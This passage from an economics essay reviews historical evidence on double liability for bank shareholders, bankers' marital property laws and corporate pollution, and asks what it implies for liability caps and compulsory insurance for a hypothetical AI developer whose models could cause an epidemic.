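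Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, concluded that double liability made banks take less risk but didn't guarantee stability when many banks were in trouble. In data from 1892 to 1930, limited-liability states had more bank failures in normal times but fewer during crises. States also differed in their economies and regulations, so comparing them is a crude test of the effect of liability rules.

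*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compares about 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Great Depression, matching neighbouring states that had different liability rules but belonged to the same Federal Reserve district. Banks with limited liability were 29% more likely to get into serious trouble, which included closing, being taken over or needing emergency capital, than banks whose shareholders had extra liability. Those shareholders paid the extra money only after a bank had failed, so the money couldn't have kept the bank open. The difference must have come from how owners, managers or depositors behaved.

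But double liability also gives depositors less reason to watch their bank, because shareholders will cover some of their losses, as Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) point out in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*. They compared banks in New York, which had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, which didn't, and used nationally regulated banks in both states to allow for local differences. They found no evidence that double liability made banks hold more cash or capital from 1925 to 1929. During the Depression, limited-liability banks lost deposits faster than double-liability banks, by 2.75 percentage points every six months.

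These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Aldunate and colleagues also found that limited-liability banks' balance sheets didn't look riskier in 1928. The owners may have made riskier loans that the balance sheets didn't show, or taken more risk once the losses began. But depositors may also have withdrawn their money because they had less protection, and some of the 29% could reflect those withdrawals rather than the owners' risk-taking.

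Other research is just as mixed. Mitchener and Richardson found that banks borrowed more relative to their capital in states with limited liability, while several other studies found no difference or the opposite. One study of 84 listed banks linked limited liability to more volatile assets, but another of about 40 New York City banks linked it to less volatile ones. County-level data from 1929 to 1933 showed no significant link between shareholders' liability and bank closures, and a study of small Dutch banks in the 1920s found that liability had a negligible effect on failures.

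### Bankers' marriages

Managers usually decide how much risk a bank takes, so their own liability might matter more than the shareholders'. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) tested this in *For Richer, for Poorer*, using bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the law passed. Two bankers in the same state could therefore have different amounts to lose depending on when they married.

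Bankers who married after a new law had less personal liability than those who married before it. Their banks borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. These bankers may have been younger or less experienced, which could explain some of the difference. But the effects were largest for those whose liability had fallen most, which inexperience wouldn't easily explain.

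Defenders of limited liability worry that people with more to lose will avoid worthwhile risks. Koudijs and colleagues looked for this effect among about 1,000 manufacturers that might have adopted steam power, then an expensive new technology. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but it made no difference whether the bankers had married before or after a law that changed their liability. At least in this case, greater liability discouraged bad loans without holding back a useful technology.

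### What carries over to AI developers

Most of the firms in these studies were far smaller than D. Four-fifths of the Texas producers had less than about $1 million in annual revenue. But the theory depends on how a firm's assets compare with the harm it might do. A producer with $100,000 that caused a $5 million blowout could pay 2% of the cost, the same share D could pay of a $5 trillion epidemic. Bestfoods also shows that large listed companies respond when the law limits what they can lose through a subsidiary. That evidence applies most directly to a rich company that puts its AI research in a thinly funded subsidiary.

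It is less clear that D would respond to a danger nobody has experienced. A Texas producer knew that its wells would need plugging and roughly how much that would cost, so leaving them unplugged was closer to avoiding a known expense than to taking a risk. D's managers might think the epidemic will never happen, in which case having more to lose wouldn't make them more careful. Insurers could also judge a driller by its record of violations, but D could have a clean record until the epidemic.

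The effect also depends on how much liability changes. Doubling what owners can lose may cover much of the shortfall when a bank fails. But if D's shareholders owed another $100 billion, the missing share of the expected loss would fall only from 45% to 38% at a tail index of 1, and from 90% to 86% at 0.5. The screening would save the company and its shareholders a combined $0.2 billion a year instead of $0.1 billion, and would still cost $2 billion. A reform that made Depression-era banks noticeably safer could therefore do almost nothing to prevent D's epidemic.

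On the other hand, one weakness of double liability would matter less. Bank depositors could watch a bank and withdraw their money, so protecting them made them less vigilant. The victims of an epidemic have no money to withdraw from D, so promising them more compensation wouldn't make D less careful.

The exit of small firms would also have different consequences in AI than in Texas. Texas had thousands of producers, and larger ones with better records could take over the wells of those that left. If an insurance mandate drove out small AI developers, their customers would probably move to companies like D. These companies can pay for more harm, but they also have the most capable models, so the public might not be safer.

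A company with plenty of money can also do serious damage. DuPont could afford the roughly one billion dollars that its pollution eventually cost it. Shapira and Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents that came out in court to argue that polluting was still a rational decision, given the chance of getting caught. Preventing the pollution would have cost less than the harm to people's health. The case shows that removing the cap on liability wouldn't be enough to make every developer careful, but we can't tell from one company that ended up in court how common such decisions are.

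These studies show that changing what a firm can lose sometimes changes its conduct. None of them compares the effect of the liability cap with that of a race like the one between AI developers, so they can't confirm or refute Trout's view that other distortions matter more.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Counting catastrophes would take too long to show whether a law had reduced the risk. Suppose five developers each have a 0.2% yearly chance of causing an epidemic, and a new law halves it. The chance of ten years without an epidemic would rise from about 90% to 95%, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence that the law had worked. Researchers would instead have to measure how much developers spend on safeguards, how long they delay releases for safety reasons, and how often outside testers can defeat their protections, for example.

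If the judgment-proof argument is right, a law that made D's owners liable for much more than $100 billion should lead D to do more to prevent epidemics but no more to prevent billing errors, which it already pays for in full. If D were instead responding to public alarm about AI, it would probably spend more on both. Researchers could therefore test the argument by comparing safeguards within one company, which would help because there are few large developers to compare with each other. They would need spending figures broken down by type of danger, which a law could require developers to keep.

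A government introducing compulsory AI insurance could also make the comparison easier by drawing lots to decide which developers had to buy it first. The Texas study is persuasive partly because producers couldn't choose when the rule would apply to them. Five or ten AI developers would still be a small sample, but each makes many decisions about releases and safeguards in a year. The early group might lose business to the others during the trial, so the gap between start dates would have to be short.

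Without such planning, even a big change in what a company can lose is hard to interpret. Anthropic roughly doubled its cash when it sold shares in November 2026, and 11 days after trading began it announced that it would pause releases of new advanced models. Having more to lose might well make a company more cautious, but Anthropic had also just told investors that AI progress had passed one of Anthropic's own warning thresholds, and one decision isn't enough to tell what difference the money made.

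Researchers should also look for companies moving risk to other firms. If a developer responded to a strict liability law by transferring its most dangerous research to a subsidiary with few assets, or by licensing its models to small firms that released them, that would be good evidence that it cared about the cap. Researchers could find this in corporate records and licensing contracts within a year or two of the law taking effect.

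Internal documents might be the most informative evidence, as they were for DuPont. Suppose D's board rejected the screening after reading a paper that counted the epidemic as a loss of $100 billion, the most D could lose, rather than the full $5 trillion. That would show that the cap affected the decision. If the paper used the full $5 trillion but recommended against screening because a rival was about to release a better model, the race would be the better explanation.
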